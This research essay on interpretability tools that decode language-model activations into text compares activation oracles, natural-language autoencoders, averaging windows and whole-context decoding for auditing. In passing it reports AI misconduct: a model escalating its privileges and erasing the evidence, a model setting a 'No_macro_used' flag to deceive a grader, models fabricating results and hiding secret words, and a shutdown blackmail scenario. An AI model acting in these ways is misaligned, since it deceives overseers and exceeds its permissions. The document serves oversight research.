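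The test resembles the earlier experiment on maths problems with missing information, in which an oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. Bauer and colleagues report a substantial improvement on their version, so the new oracles seem to use more than the local words. However, two answers can differ without either being right. Attention also carries traces of the earlier text into these activations, so an oracle could pass the test by recovering something about that text without reading anything the model concluded from it.

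### Oracles that read several positions

Reading more positions helped a lot on a test in which the oracle had to say why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider its reasoning. Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. They also gave Qwen itself the full text and asked it the same question. The oracle matched Qwen's score with about 20 activations and beat it with 50. The rate of false statements fell roughly linearly as the number of activations increased.

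Some of this improvement may come from text inversion, since 50 activations reveal far more of the text than one does. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed this problem when building their training data, so they gave the oracle a single activation in two thirds of the classification examples. With the full sequence, the oracle could answer many of these questions by text inversion.

The oracle's better performance than Qwen doesn't rule out text inversion, because the oracle had trained on questions about reasoning and Qwen hadn't. A fairer control is a second copy of Qwen trained on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text-only copy performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. If it held on every task, oracles would be no more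 useful for monitoring than a trained reader of the transcript. They could still help researchers find out what a particular activation contains, or study a model that differs from the reader.

Secrets that a model learned in training are a better test, because the prompt doesn't contain them. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles that read a whole prompt did better than oracles that read one well-chosen position, both for facts about fictional people and for a model's hidden belief about the user's gender. On the gender task, reading the last ten positions worked slightly better still, at 99.5% compared with 97.0% for the whole prompt.

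The exception was the secret-word task, where a single position was clearly better. An oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions found the word 4.4% of the time when it read the whole prompt and 21.6% when it read only the token that opens the assistant's turn. The word seems to be easiest to read at that token, and the other activations apparently interfere. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend the whole prompt as a default, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't test which position works best.

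An auditor can also ask the same question several times. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle reading one activation named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed, the oracle was right 94.3% of the time, but this left answers for only 19.4% of the items. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers recommend comparing the oracle's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", because oracles built from Qwen often answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, but its probabilities gave an AUC of 0.83.

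*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a design that reads many positions but restricts what the decoder receives. An encoder, which doesn't see the question, reduces the activation at each token to a few concepts from a learned list. The decoder then answers the question using only those concepts. This makes it easier to see what an answer could be based on, but the decoder misses anything the list doesn't cover.

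### Tests for wider natural-language autoencoders

An NLA doesn't receive a question, so its description can be correct and still leave out what an auditor needs. Bazzani and Mossing therefore designed their tests around problems that come up in audits. In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. NLA text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

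Their NLAs read the activations of Qwen3-8B. The baseline version receives one activation from layer 24 and rebuilds the same activation. The researchers trained it on texts of up to 300 tokens and limited its descriptions to 150 tokens. They used these tests:

| Test | What the description should reveal | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | A blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book | 901 posts, 849 essays, 996 book excerpts |
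| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | 876 multiple-choice questions |
| Fabrication | That Qwen invented a result | 62 clerical tasks |
| Secret word | The word that a model was trained to hide | 20 models, 100 prompts each |
| Mathematics | A plausible method behind an answer given without working | 4,913 problems |
| Steering | A concept that the researchers added at layer 12 | 58 concepts |

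The latent-knowledge test uses traits that help a model predict text but that it can't reliably report. Qwen usually identifies these traits more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the documents themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read the documents, so the evidence is in the text. The test therefore measures only information that Qwen has extracted from the text but can't reliably report.

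In the hint-influence test, the researchers give Qwen 31 questions in a row. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers ask it again without the square. They conclude that the square caused the mistake if Qwen now answers correctly, and that it made no difference if Qwen gives the same wrong answer. A judge then uses the NLA's description of the activation at the last square to try to tell whether the square caused the mistake.

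Reporting whether a hint influenced the model is harder than reporting whether the squares mark right or wrong answers, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in a similar set-up. What the squares mark is a fact about the text, while a hint's influence depends on what the model would have done if the text had been different.

In the fabrication test, Qwen gets a task such as looking up the status of a licence, but something it needs is missing or broken. The researchers kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up a result and didn't admit it. They checked whether the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without a made-up result, the judge wrongly reported one about 1% of the time.

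They trained most designs three times, each time with a different random seed. Scores on the fabrication test varied so much between seeds (they call the noise "very large") that they used the test only to study the effect of averaging activations, not to compare designs. Three seeds is a small number for the other tests too, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

### Twenty-eight layers as input

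The baseline NLA trained only on layer 24, but it can also describe activations from other layers. For six of the models that hide a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing found that it named the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. It also named a concept added at layer 12 better when it read layer 12 or 18. It did better even though these activations were unlike anything in its training, so the information was probably much easier to read in those layers.

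They therefore trained a multilayer NLA that receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at the same position, one after another:

input = (h_8(t), h_9(t), …, h_35(t))

That gives the verbalizer 28 vectors in place of one. The reconstructor still has to rebuild only h_24(t).

The multilayer NLA was better than the baseline at naming the secret word for the same six models, and at naming concepts added by steering at layer 12. On the other tests, it did about as well or better. Bazzani and Mossing say the steering result isn't surprising, since the new input includes the layer where they added the concept. They chose the six models because an early layer had worked better on those models, so the secret-word gain is probably larger than it would be for an average model.

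### Adding earlier positions

All 28 vectors come from one position and can miss a result that the model stored somewhere else. To bring in other positions, Bazzani and Mossing added a small attention step between Qwen and the verbalizer. It looks at the layer-24 activations of all earlier positions and combines them into one extra vector, z(t):

z(t) = Σ weight(s) · W_V h_24(s), summing over all positions s < t

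weight(s) = exp(τ q̂·k̂(s)) / Σ exp(τ q̂·k̂(r)), summing over all positions r < t

Here q̂ is the current activation h_24(t) and k̂(s) is W_K h_24(s), both rescaled to length 1. The matrices W_K and W_V are learned, and so is the number τ, which controls how strongly the weights favour the best matches. If τ is 0, every earlier position gets the same weight, and if it is large, z(t) comes almost entirely from one position.

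The verbalizer now receives 29 vectors, and the target is still h_24(t). This version was better than the multilayer NLA at identifying the period of a book and about equal on everything else, possibly because old-fashioned wording can occur anywhere in a passage, so combining positions gathers more clues. But clues to a writer's age or native language are also spread through a text, and those scores didn't improve.

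Training may limit what this attention step learns to fetch. It rewards fetching only information that helps rebuild the current activation, and Qwen's own attention has already moved much of what Qwen needs to that position. Suppose a contract mentions a notice period at token 40 and the current activation is at token 250, in a clause about insurance. Fetching the notice period wouldn't help rebuild that activation, so training does little to teach the NLA to fetch or mention it. The training texts were also at most 300 tokens long, so these results provide little evidence about fetching information from thousands of tokens earlier.

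A more direct approach is to give the verbalizer several whole activations. Bazzani and Mossing trained two seeds of an NLA that receives the layer-24 activations at 12 consecutive positions and reconstructs the last one. It was also better at identifying a book's period. It showed no clear difference on the other tests, except that early in training it was worse at finding secret words.

Its descriptions copied much more of the source text than the baseline's did. The longest stretch they shared with the text averaged 11.2 tokens, nearly the whole 12-token input, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. The verbalizer seems to have learned to recover the input tokens and write them down.

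Copying is a good strategy because the reconstructor can process the copied words itself. To measure how well copying alone could score, the researchers trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. A verbalizer could therefore get most of the score by copying the text, without describing how Qwen interpreted it.

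This doesn't prove that copying replaced more useful content. The 12-position NLA still did about as well as the baseline on most tests, and Bazzani and Mossing conclude that copying isn't a major problem at present. But copying makes the FVE even less informative for NLAs with wider inputs, and the incentive to copy may grow as inputs get wider.

### Averaging activations over a window

Reading more positions can also make an NLA cheaper to use. Instead of describing every activation, Bazzani and Mossing average the activations over a window of w positions and describe the average. For layer l, the average is

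average_l(t, w) = (1/w) Σ h_l(t−i)/‖h_l(t−i)‖, summing over i = 0, 1, …, w−1

Each activation is first rescaled to length 1, so that a few very large ones don't dominate. With windows of 256 tokens, a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs 40 descriptions. At up to 150 tokens each, they total at most 6,000 tokens, compared with up to 1.5 million for describing every position.

Whether averaging hides a signal depends on how many positions the signal spans. Suppose every activation contains an unrelated vector of length 1 that points in a different random direction at each position. Random directions partly cancel, so averaging over w positions shrinks these vectors to a length of about 1/√w. A signal present at every position keeps its full strength, while a signal at only one position shrinks to 1/w of its strength, which is a greater reduction than for the unrelated vectors.

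The table shows the strength of three signals relative to the unrelated material. The brief signal has a strength of 1 at one position, and the other two have a strength of 0.25 at each position where they occur:

| Signal | One position | Average of 16 | Average of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 position | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| At 16 neighbouring positions | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| At every position | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

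For example, averaging over 64 positions shrinks the unrelated material to 1/8. The brief signal shrinks to 1/64, about 0.13 times the size of the remaining unrelated material. The signal at every position stays at 0.25, now twice the size of the unrelated material. The signal that lasts for 16 positions is clearest when the window is exactly 16 positions long. Neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so the unrelated material in real activations cancels less than this, but the pattern should be similar.

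The tests showed both effects. NLA descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and the chance of finding it fell steadily as the window grew. An invented result was about equally easy to detect at any position inside the invention, and detection improved as the window grew but got worse once the window was longer than the invention. No single window length suits both cases, and an auditor who doesn't know what is in a transcript can't choose the best one beforehand.

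### Whether decoders can read an average

The language model never computes an average of 256 activations, so a decoder trained on single activations might not be able to read one. There is some evidence that NLAs can read combined vectors. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the released NLAs for four open models on word analogies, such as "king − man + woman", which should give "queen". They added and subtracted the activations of three words and had the verbalizer describe the result.

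At the position of the word itself, the descriptions named the fourth word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizer might have got the answer by association, since a description of "woman" could easily drift to "queen". To test this, the researchers looked at analogies where the third word's activation alone never led to the answer. The combined vector still led to it in 77 to 82% of descriptions. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to sums and differences, but three single words are much easier to combine than several hundred words of running text.

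Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into learned features, can work poorly on kinds of input they weren't trained on. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged Qwen2.5-7B's activations over each turn of a conversation and measured reconstruction error as a share of the total size of the vectors. An autoencoder trained on single tokens had an error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on the averages. One trained on the averages had an error of 0.097 on them but was useless on single tokens, where its error was 1.799.

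A third version, trained on both averages and single tokens, had an error of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on single tokens, each close to the best. A tool can therefore learn to read averages without losing much of its ability to read single activations.

Bazzani and Mossing trained a multiscale NLA in a similar way, using activations from all 28 layers. Three quarters of its training examples used a single position, and the rest used averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions. The reconstructor had to rebuild the same average at layer 24. With wide windows, this NLA was better than the multilayer version at finding secret words and added concepts. With a single position, the two performed similarly on most tests, but the multiscale NLA was still better at finding secret words, and Bazzani and Mossing don't know why.

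An average also reveals a different kind of information than a single token's activation does. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes in a signal and keeps slow ones. Topic, tone and persona tend to persist over many tokens, while grammar and spelling change from one token to the next. In one example, a model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The features from the averaged activations included one for incorrect answers to number puzzles. The features from single tokens covered digits and arithmetic, but not the mistake.

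Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports two further comparisons from the same project. A judge picked the correct turn from ten candidates 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the single-token ones, which often contain specific words from the text. But when asked which set described the whole turn more completely, the judge chose the averaged features 77% of the time. Averaging therefore suits questions about a long passage as a whole, but it is a poor way to find a particular detail or a brief thought.

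### Why rebuilding more layers didn't help

The multilayer NLA reads 28 layers, but its training rewards it for rebuilding only one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA may leave out useful information from other layers or positions because mentioning such information doesn't help to rebuild h_24(t). An obvious remedy is to train the NLA to rebuild more layers, so that it has to describe them too.

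They tried this with layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 in two ways. The first added four extra tokens to the end of the reconstructor's input and used each of the last five tokens to predict a different layer. The second predicted each layer from the same layer of the reconstructor. Neither was clearly better than reconstructing layer 24 alone.

Each layer adds to the one before, so a description good enough to rebuild layer 24 may already contain most of what is needed to rebuild layer 20. The descriptions could also still be at most 150 tokens long, so anything new had to replace something else. The limit may therefore be the length of the text, or how well the NLA has learned to use that length, rather than the choice of layer to rebuild.

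This result weakens the idea that NLAs omit information from other layers because training doesn't reward including it. The question remains open for other positions, because only the multiscale NLA had to rebuild activations from beyond the current position, and it rebuilds only an average.

### Why longer training made some results worse

Bazzani and Mossing combined the 28 layers, the attention step and a short final phase that rewarded accurate claims into an improved NLA. It beat the baseline on most tests, often by a large margin, but its scores on hint influence and the age of blog authors didn't improve.

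The same two scores also stopped improving with longer training. The researchers followed 12 training runs, three for each of four designs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 steps, the scores for secret words and added concepts mostly kept rising, while those for hint influence and blog age stayed flat. The scores for mathematics and the period of a book fell, even though reconstruction kept improving.

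Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations, which probably apply to different tests:

| Explanation | Tests it might apply to |
|---|---|
| The activations don't contain the information | Hint influence, blog age |
| The activations contain it, but training doesn't reward describing it | Mathematics, period of a book |
| Training rewards it, but the NLA hasn't finished learning to report it | Secret words, added concepts |

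For hint influence, the first explanation fits the earlier finding that neither NLAs nor activation oracles helped anyone predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An activation may represent the hint and the answer without representing what the answer would have been otherwise. For blog age, even Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse from the text than it did on native language or the period of a book, so Qwen may not have worked out much about age. But this is hard to prove, since a better decoder might still find something.

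The second explanation is the most worrying for auditors. Suppose an early description mentions a particular formula the model is using, and a later one quotes the last few words instead. If the quotation helps more to rebuild the activation, training favours it, even though the formula would be more useful to an auditor. This explains how reconstruction can improve while the description becomes less useful. It doesn't explain why the scores for secret words continued to rise, unless the secret word also helps reconstruction, which is plausible for models trained to give hints about that word.

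Larger NLAs show signs of the same problem, even though their descriptions generally became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught NLAs for Claude Opus 4.6 from different stages of training to answer questions. Those from later stages weren't always better, and the version from just after the warm start sometimes did best. In the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5, mentions of reward models generally became more common during training, but they also spiked about halfway through, which the researchers couldn't explain.

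An auditor can't rely on the reconstruction score to decide when an NLA has trained long enough. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the NLA with the better reconstruction at the end of training was also better at revealing secret words, but an earlier version was better at revealing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem.

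## Decoding a whole context at once: the case for and against

Even the NLAs with wider inputs describe one position, or the average of a window. Whole-context decoding would produce one description from the activations of all or most positions in a context, usually at several layers. That description could cover how the model's thoughts at different positions relate.

This differs from summarizing many single-vector readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that NLA text is plain English, so other models can search, cluster or summarize the descriptions of many activations. But whoever writes the summary sees only the descriptions. When Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA text reveals a writer's native language, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 judged each essay from descriptions of five activations. If a clue was in the activations but in none of the descriptions, Claude couldn't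 go back for it. The data-processing inequality applies at each step:

I(C; summary) ≤ I(C; descriptions) ≤ I(C; activations)

A whole-context decoder takes in all the activations together, without first describing each one separately. It could therefore combine two weak traces from different activations, neither of which would have appeared in a description of its own activation.

Asking the model about its own transcript is similar to whole-context decoding. Adding a question at the end of a context doesn't change the activations at earlier positions, because attention carries information only forwards. The model answers by attending to keys and values that it computed from those activations at every layer, so in a sense it already reads the whole grid of activations. But its training doesn't reward it for reporting what the grid contains, and it may lie. We could train a separate decoder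 to report those contents. Asking the model is therefore a natural baseline. If a whole-context decoder reveals no more than the model's own answer, it is useful only where we have reason to distrust that answer.

### General activation language models

Whole-context decoding is more a research direction than a worked-out method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sketch a related idea as future work: a general activation language model that would translate between activations and text in both directions. The half that reads activations would train on many tasks at once, such as NLA reconstruction, answering questions, inferring a user's characteristics, and predicting the results of experiments on the model. The half that writes activations would turn a description into a steering vector or a probe.

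Researchers could then ask which earlier tokens shaped a representation, or how a steering vector would change the model's behaviour, and get an answer without running the experiment. The first question is about connections between positions, but the sketch starts from what the model represents "at a given token" and doesn't call for one description of a whole context.

The NLA verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught to answer questions are a small step in this direction. They did better than a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 that had no earlier practice at turning activations into text. However, a simpler kind of practice, text inversion, often worked about as well and took less compute. The decoder first learned to reproduce up to 50 tokens of text that came just before the activation. The researchers note that a model with the full text would probably do well on all of their tests.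 Some decoders given two or three million of these text-inversion examples later ignored a question about a misleading hint and tried to write out the preceding tokens instead.

### How a whole-context decoder could work

The simplest design gives the decoder every activation in a segment, in order, and relies on attention to select the relevant ones. Activation oracles already do this for one layer of a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues describe them as treating activations as "an additional input modality alongside text".

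The decoder's input becomes too long when it includes activations from many layers. For a 10,000-token context in a 36-layer model, reading every layer gives the decoder 360,000 inputs, and attention has to compare about 1,296 times as many pairs of positions as it would with one layer. Reading three layers gives 30,000 inputs and about nine times as many pairs, which is more manageable. A designer could also compress the activations first, as Bazzani and Mossing did when they pooled all earlier positions into one extra vector, but a single pooled vector brings back some of the limits of reading one vector at a time.

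Another design keeps the NLA's training and makes one text responsible for many vectors. The reconstructor would receive the text z together with a layer l and a position t, and rebuild the activation there:

L = average of ‖h_l(t) − R(z, l, t)‖² over all layers and positions in the segment

This changes which statements explain the most variance. Suppose a model's activations represent throughout a context that it may be in a test, and that this accounts for 1% of the variance at each of 10,000 positions. A surname accounts for 30% of the variance at three positions. At one of those three positions, an NLA explains 30 times as much variance by mentioning the surname as by mentioning the possible test. Over the whole segment, the possible test accounts for 100 vectors' worth of variance (10,000 × 0.01) and the surname for 0.9 (3 × 0.30), so mentioning the possible test explains over 100 times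 as much.

The same arithmetic gives brief thoughts little weight. In the rigged calculator case, the decoded text mentioned deception at a single token. Even if that thought made up 30% of the variance at that token, it would count for only 0.3 in a segment of any length. A decoder with limited room would probably leave it out, although an investigator would want to know about it.

We don't know how much text a segment would need. NLA descriptions seem to be somewhat longer than necessary. When an independent researcher trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with a small penalty for length, the descriptions became about 40% shorter while the FVE fell by only 0.015. But a description of one activation may be wordy for reasons that don't apply to a segment. Bazzani and Mossing also saw no clear benefit when they used one text to reconstruct five layers at a single position.

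Answering questions over the grid avoids the competition for space. If an investigator asks whether the model detected that the calculator was wrong, the decoder can look for that and ignore everything else. But someone has to think of the question, and the decoder can base a guess on it.

### What reading everything together could add

An incident during the training of Claude Mythos Preview shows why connections between positions matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model, instructed to complete a task without macros, wrote a script that used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top. Nothing the model wrote explained why, but text decoded from its activations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader that the model presumed was checking its work.

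To understand this, a reader has to connect the instruction, the variable and the macro further down. A description of one activation can include that connection only if the model combined all three at that position, as it apparently did here. In other cases, a plan might be in the activations at one token and its execution in those at another, linked only by attention. A whole-context decoder would receive the activations at both tokens.

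The investigations that Lindsey describes often depend on links between positions. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, though, since reading a whole stretch of a transcript didn't help activation oracles in the tests with edited prompts. That may be because their training never required them to find such links.

Many vectors could also provide a better check on a claim. In Denamganaï's test, a single reconstruction favoured the original claim over a false one only about 60% of the time. If 11 vectors bore on the same claim and their errors were independent, most of the reconstructions would favour the original about 75% of the time. With 101 vectors, the figure would be about 98%. Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring activations have so much in common. A context of thousands of tokens might therefore provide only a few dozen separate checks on a claim about the whole context,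 and perhaps one or two on a claim about a single sentence.

Finally, writing one description of a few hundred tokens would take far less compute than writing the millions of tokens needed to describe every position separately, and a person could read the description in two minutes. Most of the computation would go into reading the activations. Training would still take a lot of compute, because each example would be thousands of tokens long.

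### Why quoting the input would win

The model computes every activation in the grid from the tokens of the context. If X is the transcript and G is the grid, then for a given model

G = f(X), so H(G | X) = 0

where H(G | X) is the uncertainty that remains about the grid once we know the transcript. A reconstructor that is a copy of the model could read a quoted transcript and compute the whole grid again, with no error except rounding. The transcript is also tiny compared with the grid.

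So if we train a decoder to write text from which the grid can be rebuilt, no text can do better than the transcript we already had, including a description of the model's thoughts. Bazzani and Mossing call repeating the context word for word a degenerate solution of NLA training, and in their experiments an NLA that read 12 positions started to copy most of its input.

In ordinary NLAs, the length limit prevents complete copying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that when space is limited, describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does, but they warn that quoting could come to dominate with enough training. A limit of 500 tokens would likewise prevent a decoder from copying a context of 10,000. But the decoder may then do best by condensing the transcript, since the reconstructor can work out from a condensed version roughly what the model would have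 thought. If that version includes the clues that made the model suspect a test, the reconstructor will tend to form the same suspicion, so stating it would improve the reconstruction little. We would then get a summary that any language model could have written from the transcript.

Giving the reconstructor the transcript, so that we score the description only on what it adds, would not fix this. A reconstructor with the transcript can compute the activations on its own, so the description adds nothing and could be blank.

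The objection seems decisive against training a whole-context decoder purely on reconstruction with a full copy of the model, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to describe. An unwritten thought is a result that the model computed from the text. It adds no information to the text, but describing it saves us from working it out ourselves. Training therefore has to reward the decoder for stating such results, which means somehow making it less useful to quote the text.

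### Weaker reconstructors

One way to encourage descriptions that include what the model has computed is to limit how much the reconstructor can compute. The reconstructor currently has exactly the layers it needs to take a quotation and recompute what the model had worked out by that point. Suppose the context contains the question "What is 17 × 23?" and the model has already computed 391. A strong reconstructor may be able to compute the answer from the question alone, but one that can read and can't multiply does better if the description includes 391.

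It is hard to limit the reconstructor's ability to reason without also limiting its ability to read. Understanding the sentence "the manager is lying to the auditor" may depend on much the same layers as inferring this from a pile of emails. If the reconstructor is too weak to understand sentences, training will reward lists of words instead. Quotation would also remain somewhat useful, because much of an activation concerns the current token, which even a very weak reconstructor can use.

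Researchers could measure how much this helps fairly easily by repeating Bazzani and Mossing's test of a reconstructor that sees only copied text, using smaller and smaller reconstructors. The results would show whether the reward for copying falls faster than the reward for describing. Until someone does this, the reply is plausible but untested.

### Training on interventions and behaviour

If researchers change the activations directly, the transcript alone no longer determines the grid, and a decoder that only quotes the transcript will miss the change. Bazzani and Mossing did this in their steering test, adding concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations. The same method could provide training data, since the researchers know which concepts they added and the text doesn't contain them.

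Because added concepts are unusually strong, a decoder trained like this might learn only to notice vectors that don't fit the surrounding text. It could then miss a suspicion that the model formed from the text, because such a suspicion does fit.

The sketch of a general activation language model includes a more demanding task, predicting the results of patching experiments. In these experiments, researchers replace some activations with others and see how the output changes. To predict the results well, a decoder has to learn what activations do, which reconstruction doesn't require. This seems the best answer to the complaint that a description can identify a state without explaining it. Producing the training data takes many experiments, but researchers can run them automatically.

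Predicting behaviour without any intervention is easier to arrange and easier to cheat at. A reader of the transcript can often guess what a model will do next, so a decoder could earn the reward by recovering the text and guessing. The reward should therefore count only the improvement over a reader who has the transcript and no description:

reward = log₂ p(outcome | transcript, z) − log₂ p(outcome | transcript)

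If the reader gives the true outcome a probability of 50% without the description and 80% with it, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. A description that only repeats the transcript earns 0. But the decoder could earn the reward by doing the reasoning for a weak reader, without reporting any of the model's own reasoning. Training a second decoder in the same way on the text instead of the activations would show how much of the reward comes from the decoder's reasoning. The decoder that reads activations might not do much better than the one that reads text, given how little such tools helped in the tests with edited prompts.

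### Describing only the difference between two models

Quotation is also less useful when the vector to describe is a difference between two models that read the same text:

Δ(t) = h_fine-tuned(t) − h_original(t)

Both models represent the words of the passage in similar ways, so much of that representation cancels out. The remainder mostly reflects changes made by fine-tuning, the further training that produced the second model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran their secret-word tests on 20 versions of each of four open models, using prompts that never mentioned the word.

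The secret word was easiest to recover from positions before the user's message, in the system prompt or the markers around it. This is strong evidence against text inversion, because the difference at these positions is the same whatever the user writes next, so the decoder can't have found the word in the prompt. For most versions, the descriptions also mentioned that version's secret far more often than the other versions'. The main exceptions were "book" and "song", which the NLA tended to mention whichever version it was decoding.

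The researchers then trained two of the NLAs further, on differences from six secret-word models and on combinations of word activations. The reward was the usual reconstruction reward plus a bonus for naming the right word. On seven secret-word models not used in training, the share of descriptions that contained the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mentions of the wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%, so the NLA hadn't just learned to list more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

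The bonus also made Qwen's descriptions less likely to include words such as "hint" and "secret", which suggest that the model is hiding something. Mentions of these words fell by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 at the worst position. Although the NLA got better at naming the word, it got worse at indicating what the model was doing with it, which may matter more to an auditor.

Broader changes were harder to describe. The researchers decoded differences for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to misbehave from bad advice in one area. An automated investigator used the results to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

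| Method | Risky financial advice | Bad medical advice | Extreme sports | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Questioning the two models | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens did best on average and needs no training. It applies the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering to the difference between the models' activations. The NLA did much better than an investigator who could only send each model up to five prompts, but its descriptions usually opened with a label for the genre and format of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The investigator reading them mistook the labels for the main finding. The decoder still produced descriptions of passages even though subtraction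 had removed much of the passage from the vector.

All of these results come from decoding one difference vector at a time. A whole-context version would try to reconstruct the differences at every position. We could safely give the reconstructor the transcript, because it could use that to compute the original model's activations but not the fine-tuned model's. The description would still have to convey how the two differ.

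However, the description might supply very little information. If training used 20 fine-tuned models, the reconstructor could learn what each of them does, and the description would only have to identify the model without explaining anything about it. That takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which a single word could convey. To avoid this, training would need a large and varied set of fine-tuned models, with others held back for testing.

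Differences between two models' activations can reveal what fine-tuning changed, but anything the models have in common cancels out along with the text. If both models' activations encode a suspicion of being tested, the difference may show no sign of it. The method also doesn't work for every pair of models. One model in the study, Qwen2.5-Coder, had been trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code, and the NLA for the original Qwen could no longer usefully describe Qwen2.5-Coder's activations.

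### Whether a narrow input is a safeguard

Even with perfect training, a decoder that reads the activations from a whole context may report its own inferences rather than the model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculated that an NLA's verbalizer is less able to do this because it receives only one activation.

Their point applies fully to whole-context decoding. Suppose one email in a blackmail scenario says that the company will shut the AI down, and another, a thousand tokens later, reveals the engineer's affair. An alert reader who sees both may conclude that somebody staged the situation. If a decoder given only one activation reports that conclusion, then probably either the model had reached it by that point or the decoder made a lucky guess. But a decoder given all the activations can reach the conclusion itself, even if the model never did.

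This seems to have happened already with the activation oracle that wrote convincing solutions to maths problems that Qwen3-8B had got badly wrong.

But a narrow input doesn't protect against every kind of invention. Single-vector NLAs often invent names and quotations, and Bauer and colleagues' oracle made fewer false statements as it received more activations. So a wider input probably makes a decoder more accurate about the text but less trustworthy about the model's conclusions. For whole-context decoding, the conclusions matter more, because we can read the text ourselves.

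We could measure the trade-off using contexts in which the model demonstrably missed something, such as a contradiction between two clauses of a contract. A faithful decoder shouldn't report that the model noticed the contradiction. If such reports become more common as the decoder receives more positions, then limiting the positions does protect against false reports, and the size of the increase measures how much protection we lose by removing the limit. The model's failure to take the contradiction into account isn't enough to show that it missed it, because a model can notice a problem and still ignore it.

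### Losing the location

A single-vector description applies to a known layer and position, and several findings have depended on knowing them. The researchers needed this information to argue that Claude hadn't planned its deception in the rigged calculator case, and to steer Claude at the one token where it strongly encoded the reward for even numbers. A statement with no position attached, such as "the model was aware of deceiving the user", would not have been enough for either.

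A whole-context decoder could give a position for each claim, for instance by saying that the plan to hide the macro appears at the variable's name. The positions could be wrong, like anything else in the text, but we can check them. One way is to decode the activation at that position by itself with an ordinary NLA. If that description also mentions hiding something, the claim has support from a decoder with only one activation to infer from. Using whole-context descriptions to decide where to look seems the most sensible approach until we know how often their claims are inferred rather than read from the activations.

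The other check is to remove activations from the input and see whether the verbalizer still makes the claim. In this respect, a wide input is easier to study than a narrow one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that we can't tell which aspects of an activation led a verbalizer to a statement, but we can easily leave out whole positions. If a claim depends on a single position out of 10,000, we can find it by halving the input about 14 times and generating a new description each time.

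The search is less informative when a claim depends on several positions. If it depends on two, removing either one makes the claim disappear. Attention also copies results forward, so later activations may carry traces of a thought that began much earlier. The decoder could therefore still describe a plan from these copies after we delete the position where the model formed it.
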